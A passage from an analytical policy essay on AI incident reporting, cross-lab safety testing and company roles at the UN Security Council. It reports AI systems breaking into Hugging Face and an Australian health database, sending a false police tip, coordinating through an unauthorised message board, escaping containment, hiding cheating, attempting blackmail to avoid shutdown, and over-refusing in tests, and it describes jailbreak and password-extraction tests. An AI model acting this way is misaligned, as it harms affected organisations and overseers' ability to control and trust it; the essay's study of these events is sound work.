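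The delay combines two failures. A company can be slow to find out what its model did, or it can find out promptly and be slow to tell anyone. A hotline helps with neither. The first calls for better internal monitoring, and the second for a duty to report.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

The most recent case went differently. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on cryptography. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. They told the US government before telling the public. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their techniques. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

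Washington then passed the information on. On 2 December, three days before the statement, the National Security Agency urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the American government had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed the discovery was real. Washington thus relayed a warning from private companies to an ally, much as a CERT might.

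It is less clear that Washington would pass such a warning to a rival. A government that learns of a flaw in widely used encryption may be able to read other countries' messages until they fix it, and it would give up that advantage by alerting them. By publishing their statement, the companies told everyone, including officials in Beijing, that the weaknesses existed, without revealing how to exploit them. A public announcement like this can serve part of a hotline's purpose when a government might prefer to stay silent.

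The discovery also came from difficult mathematics that developers were testing the models on, and it mattered to every government without any accident or malfunction. A channel limited to malfunctions would leave this case out. Participants in the 2023 workshop had wanted incident sharing to cover dangerous new abilities as well as misuse.

### Alerts between companies

Companies are already full parties to one information-sharing arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities that could make a model unsafe, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

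This is a more formal version of the exchange between labs on the 2023 list. The companies that compete most directly can now warn each other without waiting for a treaty. If one lab finds a way around its model's safeguards, for example, its competitors can check whether it also works on theirs.

However, the agreement does little for relations between states. All six members were American companies, so it gives no Chinese developer a right to a warning. Hugging Face was not a signatory either, so the agreement did not oblige OpenAI to warn it about the July breach by OpenAI's models. Members also exchange information in confidence, which makes them more willing to be frank, but foreign governments do not see the reports and so cannot be reassured by them.

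### Legal duties to report

Two sets of rules now require some developers to tell a public authority about serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers that break the law can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

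The law defines an incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, and the law sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring can count without anyone being hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

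The false police tip would almost certainly not qualify. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a small model such as Haiku may fall below that threshold. Even for a larger model, a message that ends up in a spam folder doesn't injure anyone. The Australian case and the Hugging Face breach probably don't meet the definition either, unless the models were deceiving OpenAI at the time.

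The European Union's rules are broader and faster. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The breach of Hugging Face looks more like a reportable incident under the European code than under the Californian law, although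 it is less clear that the code covers a model still in testing than one on the market.

Under both sets of rules, the deadline starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a developer that watches its models closely will often have to report sooner than one that does not. If Anthropic took most of the two months to discover the false tip, a 15-day deadline would have made little difference to the Philadelphia police.

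Neither set of rules provides for sending reports to a rival country. California's emergency services office may forward a report to the federal government, but need not. Washington could then use the channel to Beijing. Jerry McNerney, a Californian state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation with China might be slow and that California could go first, building trust and setting rules that others could adopt later. California has a reporting law and many of the leading developers. But the US Constitution bars states from making treaties, and an emergency services office is poorly placed to judge what a Chinese official might mistake for an attack.

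### Why alerts may be late or missing

The 2023 list left open what counts as an incident. Governments have made some progress on defining this domestically, but they have not agreed on a definition with each other. In September 2026, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged Washington and Beijing to find a way to define urgent safety concerns. Yuyuan Tantian also puts a shared definition first, asking which behaviours amount to a serious loss of control.

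If the reporting threshold is low, operators will receive so many reports of minor misbehaviour that they may overlook a dangerous incident. If it is as high as California's, no one will use the channel until people have been hurt, and a misunderstanding can start well before that. Officials could test a draft definition by asking whether they would have wanted a call about each of the events of 2026. The Australian case seems to warrant a call most clearly, because the system belonged to a foreign government. The police tip probably does not, unless the same model was contacting authorities abroad.

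Secrecy is a harder problem. A full account of how a model broke into a system would help someone else do it, and would also reveal to a rival what the model can do and how well its developer monitors it. Removing names from reports works in aviation, where there are thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and a rival could often guess which one had filed an anonymous report. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details. That may be enough for an urgent alert, since a Chinese official who sees an intrusion needs to know that a model being tested caused it and that its developer has stopped it, but not how the model broke in.

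A company that reports also takes a legal risk. Unauthorised access to a computer is a crime in many countries, and courts have rarely had to decide who is responsible when a model does it without instructions. An early and candid report could become evidence against the company that wrote it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, which protects companies from embarrassment but not from liability. Pilots in the United States have more protection. If they report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA within ten days, the regulator will usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation. A similar arrangement for AI developers would encourage early reports. It would also reduce the pressure on them to prevent incidents, so it would have to exclude recklessness and repeated failures.

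Without such a bargain, a company has several reasons to delay reporting. It may hope the event will prove harmless, and a report could worry customers or prompt regulators to look more closely. Reporting was easier in the cryptography case because the discovery also advertised how capable the models were.

Governments can have similar motives. The US government might withhold an alert to protect an American company's reputation or to hide a capability, and the Chinese government might do the same for a Chinese developer. Yuyuan Tantian's call for consequences when a side fails to report would cover these cases too, but neither government has publicly said what those consequences might be.

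## What happens when rival companies test each other's models?

The 2023 list proposed that rival companies look for dangers together before something goes wrong, through collaborative red teaming and by sharing datasets and evaluations. Companies have since tried both ideas.

### The public test at DEF CON

The first large trial took place in August 2023, within two weeks of the proceedings' publication. Visitors to the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas had 50 minutes each at a laptop to try to make chatbots misbehave. Eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, supplied models, and the software hid which company's model a visitor was using. Visitors chose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a credit card number it had instructions to protect. Judges awarded points for successful attempts.

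Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped run the event, published the results in *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* (2024). The 2,244 participants held more than 17,000 conversations with the models, and judges accepted about 15 per cent of these as successful attacks. Some of the most effective methods, such as asking for a story or getting the model to play a role, were hard to tell apart from ordinary use.

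The exercise supported a claim in the 2023 proceedings that people need little background in machine learning to red-team a model. Community college students took part alongside professional hackers. It achieved less as a confidence-building measure, because the companies did not test each other's models and the published results do not identify which model failed at what. A foreign official who read them would learn only that American chatbots in general had weaknesses. The eight competitors probably would not have taken part without anonymity.

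### OpenAI and Anthropic, summer 2025

Two years later, in June and July 2025, two of the same companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's models. They published separate reports in August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise a "first-of-its-kind joint evaluation".

OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. All six models were already available to the public. OpenAI reached the Claude models through Anthropic's public application programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to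 safety-test rival models*, wrote that the companies had "briefly opened up their closely guarded AI models". This slightly overstates OpenAI's access, which was much the same as a paying customer's apart from the relaxed safeguards.

OpenAI's tests covered four areas. The first was whether a model obeys its developer's standing instructions when a user tries to override them. In one test, the instructions contained a secret password and the user tried to extract it. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores. In another, users pressed the model over several turns to break its instructions, and the Claude models did slightly better than o3. OpenAI had expected this because its red teamers had developed the attacks against OpenAI's own models.

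The second area was jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's training to refuse. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each one in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored somewhat lower than o3 and o4-mini, and were most vulnerable to questions about the past. For example, both Claude models gave a list when asked which tactics for promoting racism had been most effective in the past. But after reading the failures themselves, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of the gap came from their automatic grader, which often marked a polite change of subject as a failure.

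OpenAI tested the third area, hallucination, by asking factual questions without letting the models search the web. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often, so they gave more correct answers and more false ones. On one set of short questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. The companies seem to have made different choices about when a model should guess.

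The last area was scheming, meaning deception in pursuit of a goal. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety testing group, had built 13 scenarios, and OpenAI ran each 100 times. In one, an AI agent promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds it could do much better by breaking the promise. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models overall. Each company had one reasoning model among the best performers and one among the worst.

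Anthropic relied more on simulated conversations. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, AI agents based on Claude played users and drew the OpenAI models into long exchanges in unusual situations. One agent carried out 50 investigations of each model, each lasting about 100 turns. Researchers also wrote scenarios by hand in which a model could, for example, leak documents or deny someone medical care.

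GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. Often a direct request was enough. All the models sometimes attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down when the scenario gave them a strong reason and an easy opportunity. Some models, most often Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, came to endorse simulated users' delusions after some initial resistance. The o3 model refused requests inappropriately in about 4 per cent of extreme cases, compared with less than 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. But on most measures Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4.

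### How much did the exchange prove?

Both reports contain results that their publishers had a commercial reason to leave out. Anthropic ranked a competitor's model above its own flagship, and OpenAI gave reasons to discount most of its own lead on jailbreaks. This makes the reports more credible than a system card in which a company assesses only itself.

Publishing the results hurt the companies less than it might have. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 about three weeks before the reports came out, and it claimed in its report that GPT-5 had improved in several of the areas where Anthropic found problems, including cooperation with misuse and flattery of users. The exercise did not include GPT-5, so readers had to take OpenAI's word for this.

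Both companies disclosed limits of their tests. OpenAI warned against exact comparisons, since each company knows its own models better and has better access to them. It had developed almost all of its scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. Anthropic acknowledged that its scenarios were artificial. It also used its own Claude models to summarise and score many of the results, including those from OpenAI's models. Most of Anthropic's tests used a text format that does not follow OpenAI's API guidance, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

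The exercise was most useful for showing each company what its own tests had missed. OpenAI wrote that some of Anthropic's scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing, covered topics that its own research did not prioritise. A company can benefit from learning about such gaps even if the scores are too rough to compare.

### The agreement that nobody signed

The 2025 exchange was a pilot. In 2026 the two companies and their lawyers discussed a more formal, legally binding agreement to run a series of tests on each other's models for vulnerabilities or potential dangers. The Information reported the talks that September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, and Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news service, summarised the terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* ("Report: OpenAI and Anthropic are in talks to stress-test each other"). Each company would have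 had API access to the models the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones, and both would have guaranteed not to keep the other's data.

A binding agreement would have been the main advance on the 2025 pilot, because neither company could have quietly stopped cooperating when a test became embarrassing. The scope was no wider, however, and none of the reported terms would have required a company to publish the results or delay a release because of them.

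Nobody has publicly explained why the agreement fell through. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that it reached the contracting stage and repeats a podcast's account that the companies abandoned it "for unknown reasons". Ehsan, writing for investors, offers several possible explanations but no evidence that any of them was the reason.

The most interesting is legal liability. If a rival warns a company in writing that its model is dangerous, and the company sells it anyway, the warning could be used against it in court after an accident. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with both, proposed a similar testing scheme at a conference and said that the liability "would be enormous". Fear of a lawsuit could make companies take a rival's warnings seriously, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to advise against joining. The argument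 fits the 2026 draft only loosely, because it assumes that the warning arrives before the model goes on sale, and the draft covered only models already on sale.

Public reports do not establish whether the talks resumed. In mid-September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The article does not mention mutual testing. Ehsan quotes Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, calling mutual testing "the smartest safety idea in months". Suleyman is not a neutral judge, because Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic and could profit from selling tested models to banks and hospitals.

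### Testing without permission

Companies can already study rivals' released models without a contract. In an October 2025 study described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers put more than 300,000 questions about conflicting values to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. In July 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues reported in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that models from several developers had sabotaged code and assisted fraud in experiments. The team included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

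A contract can still give testers a model with relaxed safeguards and protect them from suddenly losing access. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for safety tests, but it could reverse that choice.

### Export controls and trade secrets

American export law makes some of the most important tests hard to share. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations restrict who may receive technical information about items on a weapons list, which includes some technologies that also have civilian uses. To test whether a model can give working instructions for a chemical weapon, a red team needs questions and an answer key. Both the answer key and the model's output may be controlled, so an American company could not simply send them to a tester in Beijing.

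According to Shoker and colleagues, many labs avoid the problem by testing only with information the rules do not cover. This keeps the tests legal but leaves out some of the most dangerous knowledge. The proceedings suggest starting early, before models can discover new compounds, with datasets of facts that are public but hard to find. The 2025 exchange shows another way to avoid the problem, because Anthropic could see that a model had agreed to help with a biological weapon without checking whether the model's instructions would work.

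Sharing a test can also spoil it, because developers may then train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and a high score would mean little. This is less of a problem for tools that generate new tests. Anthropic released one in October 2025, called Petri, which uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built on Petri to simulate a coding agent at work inside an AI company, because models that recognise a test may behave differently. Petri is probably the clearest success so far for the 2023 proposal on sharing evaluations, and it required no agreement between rivals.

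Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle when testers want to look inside a model. Ehsan argues that testing shows a competitor a model's abilities and weak points, and that the competitor could use the model's answers for distillation, or training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. With ordinary API access, the added risk seems small, since any customer can collect answers too. The 2026 draft's promise not to keep data addressed the same fear, although neither company could easily have checked that the other had deleted everything.

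The risk is greater for a model's written reasoning, because a competitor could learn a lot from it about how to train a reasoning model. But that reasoning is also some of the best evidence a tester can have. OpenAI found that o3 was typically explicit in its reasoning when it planned to lie, while Claude Opus 4 often avoided such language even when it deceived. A tester who saw only the final answers would miss that difference.

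### What could a foreign government learn?

A Chinese official reading the 2025 reports would learn how six American products behaved in tests that two American companies chose. The official could not easily repeat the tests, because neither company offers its models in China. The models that worry governments most may also not be on sale. The OpenAI model that entered an Australian government system in June 2026 was still in internal training and evaluation, so the unsigned agreement would probably not have covered it.

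Government testers have sometimes had better access. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at AISI tested four models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 before its release, to find out whether they would sabotage safety research. The testers could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. Even a friendly government's testers therefore depend on what each company decides to show them, while an evaluator working inside a company could see more.

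Institutes from several countries have also tested models together. In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran a joint exercise on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and later rounds involved more countries. These exercises help governments agree on methods, since small differences in how testers ask a question can change a score. China was not a founding member of the network that organised them.

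American officials have tested Chinese models, but not in a way likely to build confidence. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreaking method, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The commerce secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The findings may well be accurate, but a Chinese reader could reasonably see them as trade policy.

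The Americans did not need DeepSeek's help, because anyone can download its models. Chinese testers have no such access to the leading American models, so a fair exchange would require more from American companies than from Chinese ones. Bessent's more modest plan is for the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release. This would avoid the problem at first, because officials can discuss methods without handing over a model or any weapons data.

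## What part do companies play in talks between states?

Employees of North American AI companies were privately discussing safety with Chinese experts more than three years before Bessent proposed comparing test methods with Beijing. Executives have since also addressed diplomats in public, most prominently at the UN Security Council in September 2026.

### Private meetings in Geneva

The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that two private meetings took place in Geneva in July and October 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere sent scientists and policy specialists. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. Google DeepMind was briefed on the discussions but did not attend, and ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, three of China's largest technology companies, did not take part.

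The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation known mainly for its work on conflicts in the Middle East, convened the talks. According to one participant, officials in the White House and the British and Chinese governments knew about them. As with other track 2 talks, governments could learn from the conversation without being responsible for it.

The participants discussed technical cooperation and policy. Some of their ideas reportedly contributed to the Security Council's first meeting on AI, also in July 2023, and to Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. They planned further sessions on how to make AI systems respect each society's laws and values.

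One attendee told the newspaper that nobody could set international safety standards without agreement among the groups present, and that such an agreement would make it easier to bring in others. That probably overstates the group's influence, since Google and the large Chinese developers were missing, and professors at Tsinghua could not change how Baidu trained its models. The meetings were better suited to learning, because company staff knew how their employers tested models, while people from state-backed institutions probably had a better sense of what Beijing would accept. But the evidence that the meetings were valuable comes from the people who organised or attended them.

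The International Dialogues on AI Safety, another series of unofficial meetings, published a statement on "red lines" that Chinese and Western scientists signed in Beijing in March 2024. One red line was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Most of the signatories were academics, but a few worked for Chinese developers such as Zhipu AI. They signed as individuals, so the statement did not bind their employers.

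Chinese companies have also attended official events. Alibaba and Tencent went to the British summit in 2023, and Zhipu AI joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in signing safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

Chinese technology companies have recently become harder to reach, at least for Americans. Razdan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that they had refused to meet a delegation of congressional advisers on a fact-finding trip. Observers saw this as a sign of a new Chinese approach to technology diplomacy. The trip also came at a bad time, because Washington was accusing Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of improperly using Anthropic's models. The refusal does not prove that unofficial channels have closed, because a company that refuses to meet a rival country's legislative advisers might still send an engineer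 to a private meeting in Geneva.

### From one company to three at the Security Council

The UN Security Council, which is responsible for international peace and security, held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was the only company representative to speak. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also briefed the members.

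Clark told the Council that governments could not leave the development of AI to companies alone. He warned that people could misuse AI systems, for example to build biological weapons, and that the systems could behave in ways their developers had not predicted. He mainly asked for reliable ways to test AI systems, since nobody had agreed on how to test them.

At the meeting covered in Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023), member states spoke in general terms. China warned that AI must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, chaired the meeting and called for global governance of the technology.

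Companies did not immediately become regular speakers at the UN Security Council. In December 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued before the Council for open-source models that many countries could help develop. At the debate the following September, the briefers were the UN Secretary-General and two scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

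On 23 September 2026 the Council heard from chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, convened the meeting. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the first Council meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Bengio also spoke, this time as co-chair of a UN scientific panel on AI. The meeting was a briefing, so no government had to accept or reject what the executives proposed.

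### What the executives proposed

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei set out three steps for governments. They would start with small agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then set up a global system of alerts. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the verification systems would also let states assess what the most advanced models can do. The alerts would cover incidents significant to global security and would come with common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control.

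The first step, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, would be easy partly because it would require little of states. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any means, so for them the ban would mostly repeat an existing duty. It might still get governments used to making agreements about AI.

The second step is much more demanding. Governments could not assess frontier models without examining them, so companies like Anthropic would be subject to verification. The 2023 proceedings, whose authors included two Anthropic employees, warned that intrusive monitoring might be politically impossible in the near term. In the third step, companies would provide information for the alerts. No company would owe a duty to a foreign government at any point in the reported plan.

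Amodei's order is roughly the reverse of the Cold War order, in which the hotline came first and verification more than twenty years later. Washington and Beijing have followed the older pattern, agreeing on an incident channel that same week without any means of verification. A good argument for this is that an alert system can start with two willing governments and a telephone number, while inspectors would need legal powers and access to trade secrets. Waiting for verification could delay alerts by many years.

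Altman made similar proposals, but in no particular order. According to Xinhua, he wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and a fast, accurate system for reporting and classifying incidents. He also wanted secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. A power company might therefore learn of a danger directly, whereas the hotlines on the 2023 list would connect only states.

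Altman also proposed that developers not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. This could seriously limit development, depending on who judges the evidence. If each company judges its own, the condition is close to what the companies already say they do.

In July, Altman had proposed in an opinion article that the United States lead an international AI forum, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum would set standards, provide impartial analysis and make AI available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council that no person, company or country should use the most powerful models to impose a worldview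 on everyone else. The two positions are compatible if the forum is open to all and its rules are fair. But a Chinese diplomat could reasonably suspect that a US-led forum that rewarded members with access to American models would be a way to organise the world around American companies.

Delangue spoke as the head of a company that OpenAI's models had broken into two months earlier. He called for stronger global standards on monitoring and disclosing incidents, and suggested that companies should have to share full "agent traces", the records of what an AI agent did. Of the executives' reported proposals, this one would place the clearest duty on developers. The traces might also show other attackers how to repeat a break-in, so a workable version would probably need to delay sharing them or delete some details.

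Delangue disagreed with the other two about the main danger. He thought it was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", meaning that attackers could have better tools than defenders, and a handful of companies and countries could have far more than the rest. He proposed wider use of open-source tools as a remedy. He also warned against fear-based narratives and science-fiction imagery, shortly after Amodei told the same meeting that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole.

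### How governments replied

The United States, the government with the most power over all three companies, opposed new international controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that Kratsios also saw worries about control as no reason to pause development, and offered to share the technology's benefits with allies and partners. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

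American policy was less uniform than these speeches suggest. Roytburg points out that Bessent had just proposed an alert mechanism to China, which was close to the last step in Amodei's sequence. The administration seems to have objected mainly to new global institutions and limits on development, and less to a narrow arrangement with one rival.

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that the companies themselves were saying governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster, and added, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global safety standards. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared AI to atomic energy and wanted states to write common rules within the UN.

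China's ambassador, Fu Cong, also supported global governance, but with different concerns. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that he warned against "digital hegemony" by major powers, called for more open-source cooperation and wanted technology companies to accept public regulation and oversight. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia's deputy ambassador insisted that each state should decide its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments, which would exclude companies from negotiations.

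Pakistan's foreign minister agreed that humans must keep control of AI, but warned that steps taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American controls on chip exports, or of rules that would favour a few top models over open ones. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 countries. Liberia's ambassador argued that the Council should not wait for a disaster to act, and cautioned against both too much and too little regulation.

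### The missing Chinese companies

Two Chinese developers of open models, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had been expected to speak. On the day of the meeting, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cited a Reuters report that their representatives would brief the Council (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). The article quoted Chinese experts who welcomed the invitation as a sign of the growing role of Chinese companies.

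Neither Chinese company appears to have spoken. Xinhua's Chinese-language report names Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue as invited speakers but does not mention either firm, and nobody seems to have explained publicly what happened. The companies may have preferred to leave the subject to their ambassador. Moonshot also had an awkward relationship with Amodei because of the American accusation that it had misused Anthropic's models.

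As a result, every company that briefed the Council was American, as in 2023, but this time no Chinese scientist briefed it either. Chinese diplomats could hear Altman and Amodei describe how their companies handle danger, but American diplomats could not ask anyone who trains models in China about the same subject. If companies contribute mainly technical knowledge to diplomacy, the Council lacked the knowledge that Chinese companies could have provided.

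### Knowledge without a mandate

Companies are usually invited to talks between states because they know things about their models that diplomats do not. Delangue's speech is the best example. When Hugging Face tried to use closed American models to defend itself against the July attack, their safeguards blocked its requests, so it turned to an open model from China. A diplomat drafting rules on safeguards would want to know that they can also obstruct the victim of an attack, and would be unlikely to learn this from another government.

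Altman and Amodei had valuable first-hand knowledge too, but press accounts of their speeches contain little of it. Bengio gave the Council a fuller account of the summer's incidents. As Stanciuc reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026), he said agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating. Amodei spent part of his speech on a discovery Anthropic had announced, which might have uses in gene therapy. He also said his company believed it had "the best track record in the industry" for preventing the risks he described, a claim the ambassadors had no means of checking.

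Australia's experience also raises doubts about how willingly companies share what they know. On the day Altman asked the Council for quick and accurate incident reporting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database in June. According to The News International, Australia learned of the intrusion only months after it happened. Altman's proposal was good, but OpenAI did not need an international agreement to warn the Australian government sooner.

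Altman said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, which belonged to democratic processes and accountable governments, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Amodei said that managing the risks was bigger than any one company. Most of the states that replied, including Britain, China and Russia, agreed with both executives. The American position was the exception in practice, because without new international rules, most decisions about these models stay with the companies, subject to domestic law.

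A company can make promises about its own conduct without a mandate. In ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), Altman says that OpenAI has slowed down unilaterally before and will do so again, and Amodei promises to slow down as much as safety requires. Both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace. A release may be consistent with such a promise, because the new model may have passed every test, but a foreign government has no way of knowing whether it did and no remedy if the company changes its mind.

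No one in the chamber could treat the executives' words as assurances from the United States, because the US representative argued against much of what they wanted. Other governments may find the executives more believable because they were clearly not repeating official policy, but their independence also limits what they can deliver. Amodei can open Anthropic's models to foreign inspectors only if the US government allows it, and the government has already used export controls to restrict some of those models.

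### Open models, closed models

Bengio told the Council that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt. He rejected that suspicion because independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour. But a company can describe a real danger and still prefer the remedy that suits its business, and the remedies the executives proposed matched their companies' products quite closely.

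OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, which customers can use but not download. They proposed testing standards, verification and a coordinated pace at the frontier. Roytburg observes that a few well-funded companies could meet such requirements most easily. Hugging Face makes its money from open models and wanted more of them. According to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), it had also agreed to be bought by Nvidia, which sells chips to companies that run either kind of model and would gain from having more such customers. Meta was releasing open models when LeCun praised them before the Council in 2024.

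Governments have similar interests. China's leading developers publish many of their models, and its ambassador asked for open-source cooperation. Pakistan, which has no frontier developer, worried about losing access. So when Delangue called for open tools, he was on the same side as China and Pakistan, and a diplomat could not settle the question by company nationality alone.

Both sides have a reasonable safety argument. Hugging Face's defenders needed a model that would not refuse to help them. But a developer cannot recall an open model after release, and users can remove its safeguards, so open models would make Amodei's ban on AI-made biological weapons harder to enforce. Both facts are true, though commercial interest helps to explain which one each executive emphasised.

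The companies' commercial differences did not divide them on incident reporting. Altman, Amodei and Delangue all wanted it, as did Bengio, who called for a common definition of an incident and a shared way to report one. Agreement between companies with opposed interests is better evidence for a measure than support from one side alone, although all three might still prefer reporting to something stricter. Bengio went further and called for the licensing of frontier AI. He also rejected the idea that competition leaves the companies no choice, saying that "the race is not a law of nature" but the product of choices they had made.

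Bengio's panel offers governments technical advice from a source that does not sell models. Shortly before the Council met, the panel published its own account of how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broken into Hugging Face. But it still depends largely on what companies choose to disclose about internal events.

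## Have companies delivered the transparency they promised?

Several groups of researchers have scored how well AI companies keep their transparency promises, and most of the scores are low. A low score can mean that a company broke a clear promise, that the promise was too vague to test, or that the company kept it and still told outsiders very little. Only the first suggests bad faith, but a rival government learns little in any of the three cases.

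### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models, and looked for answers in each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

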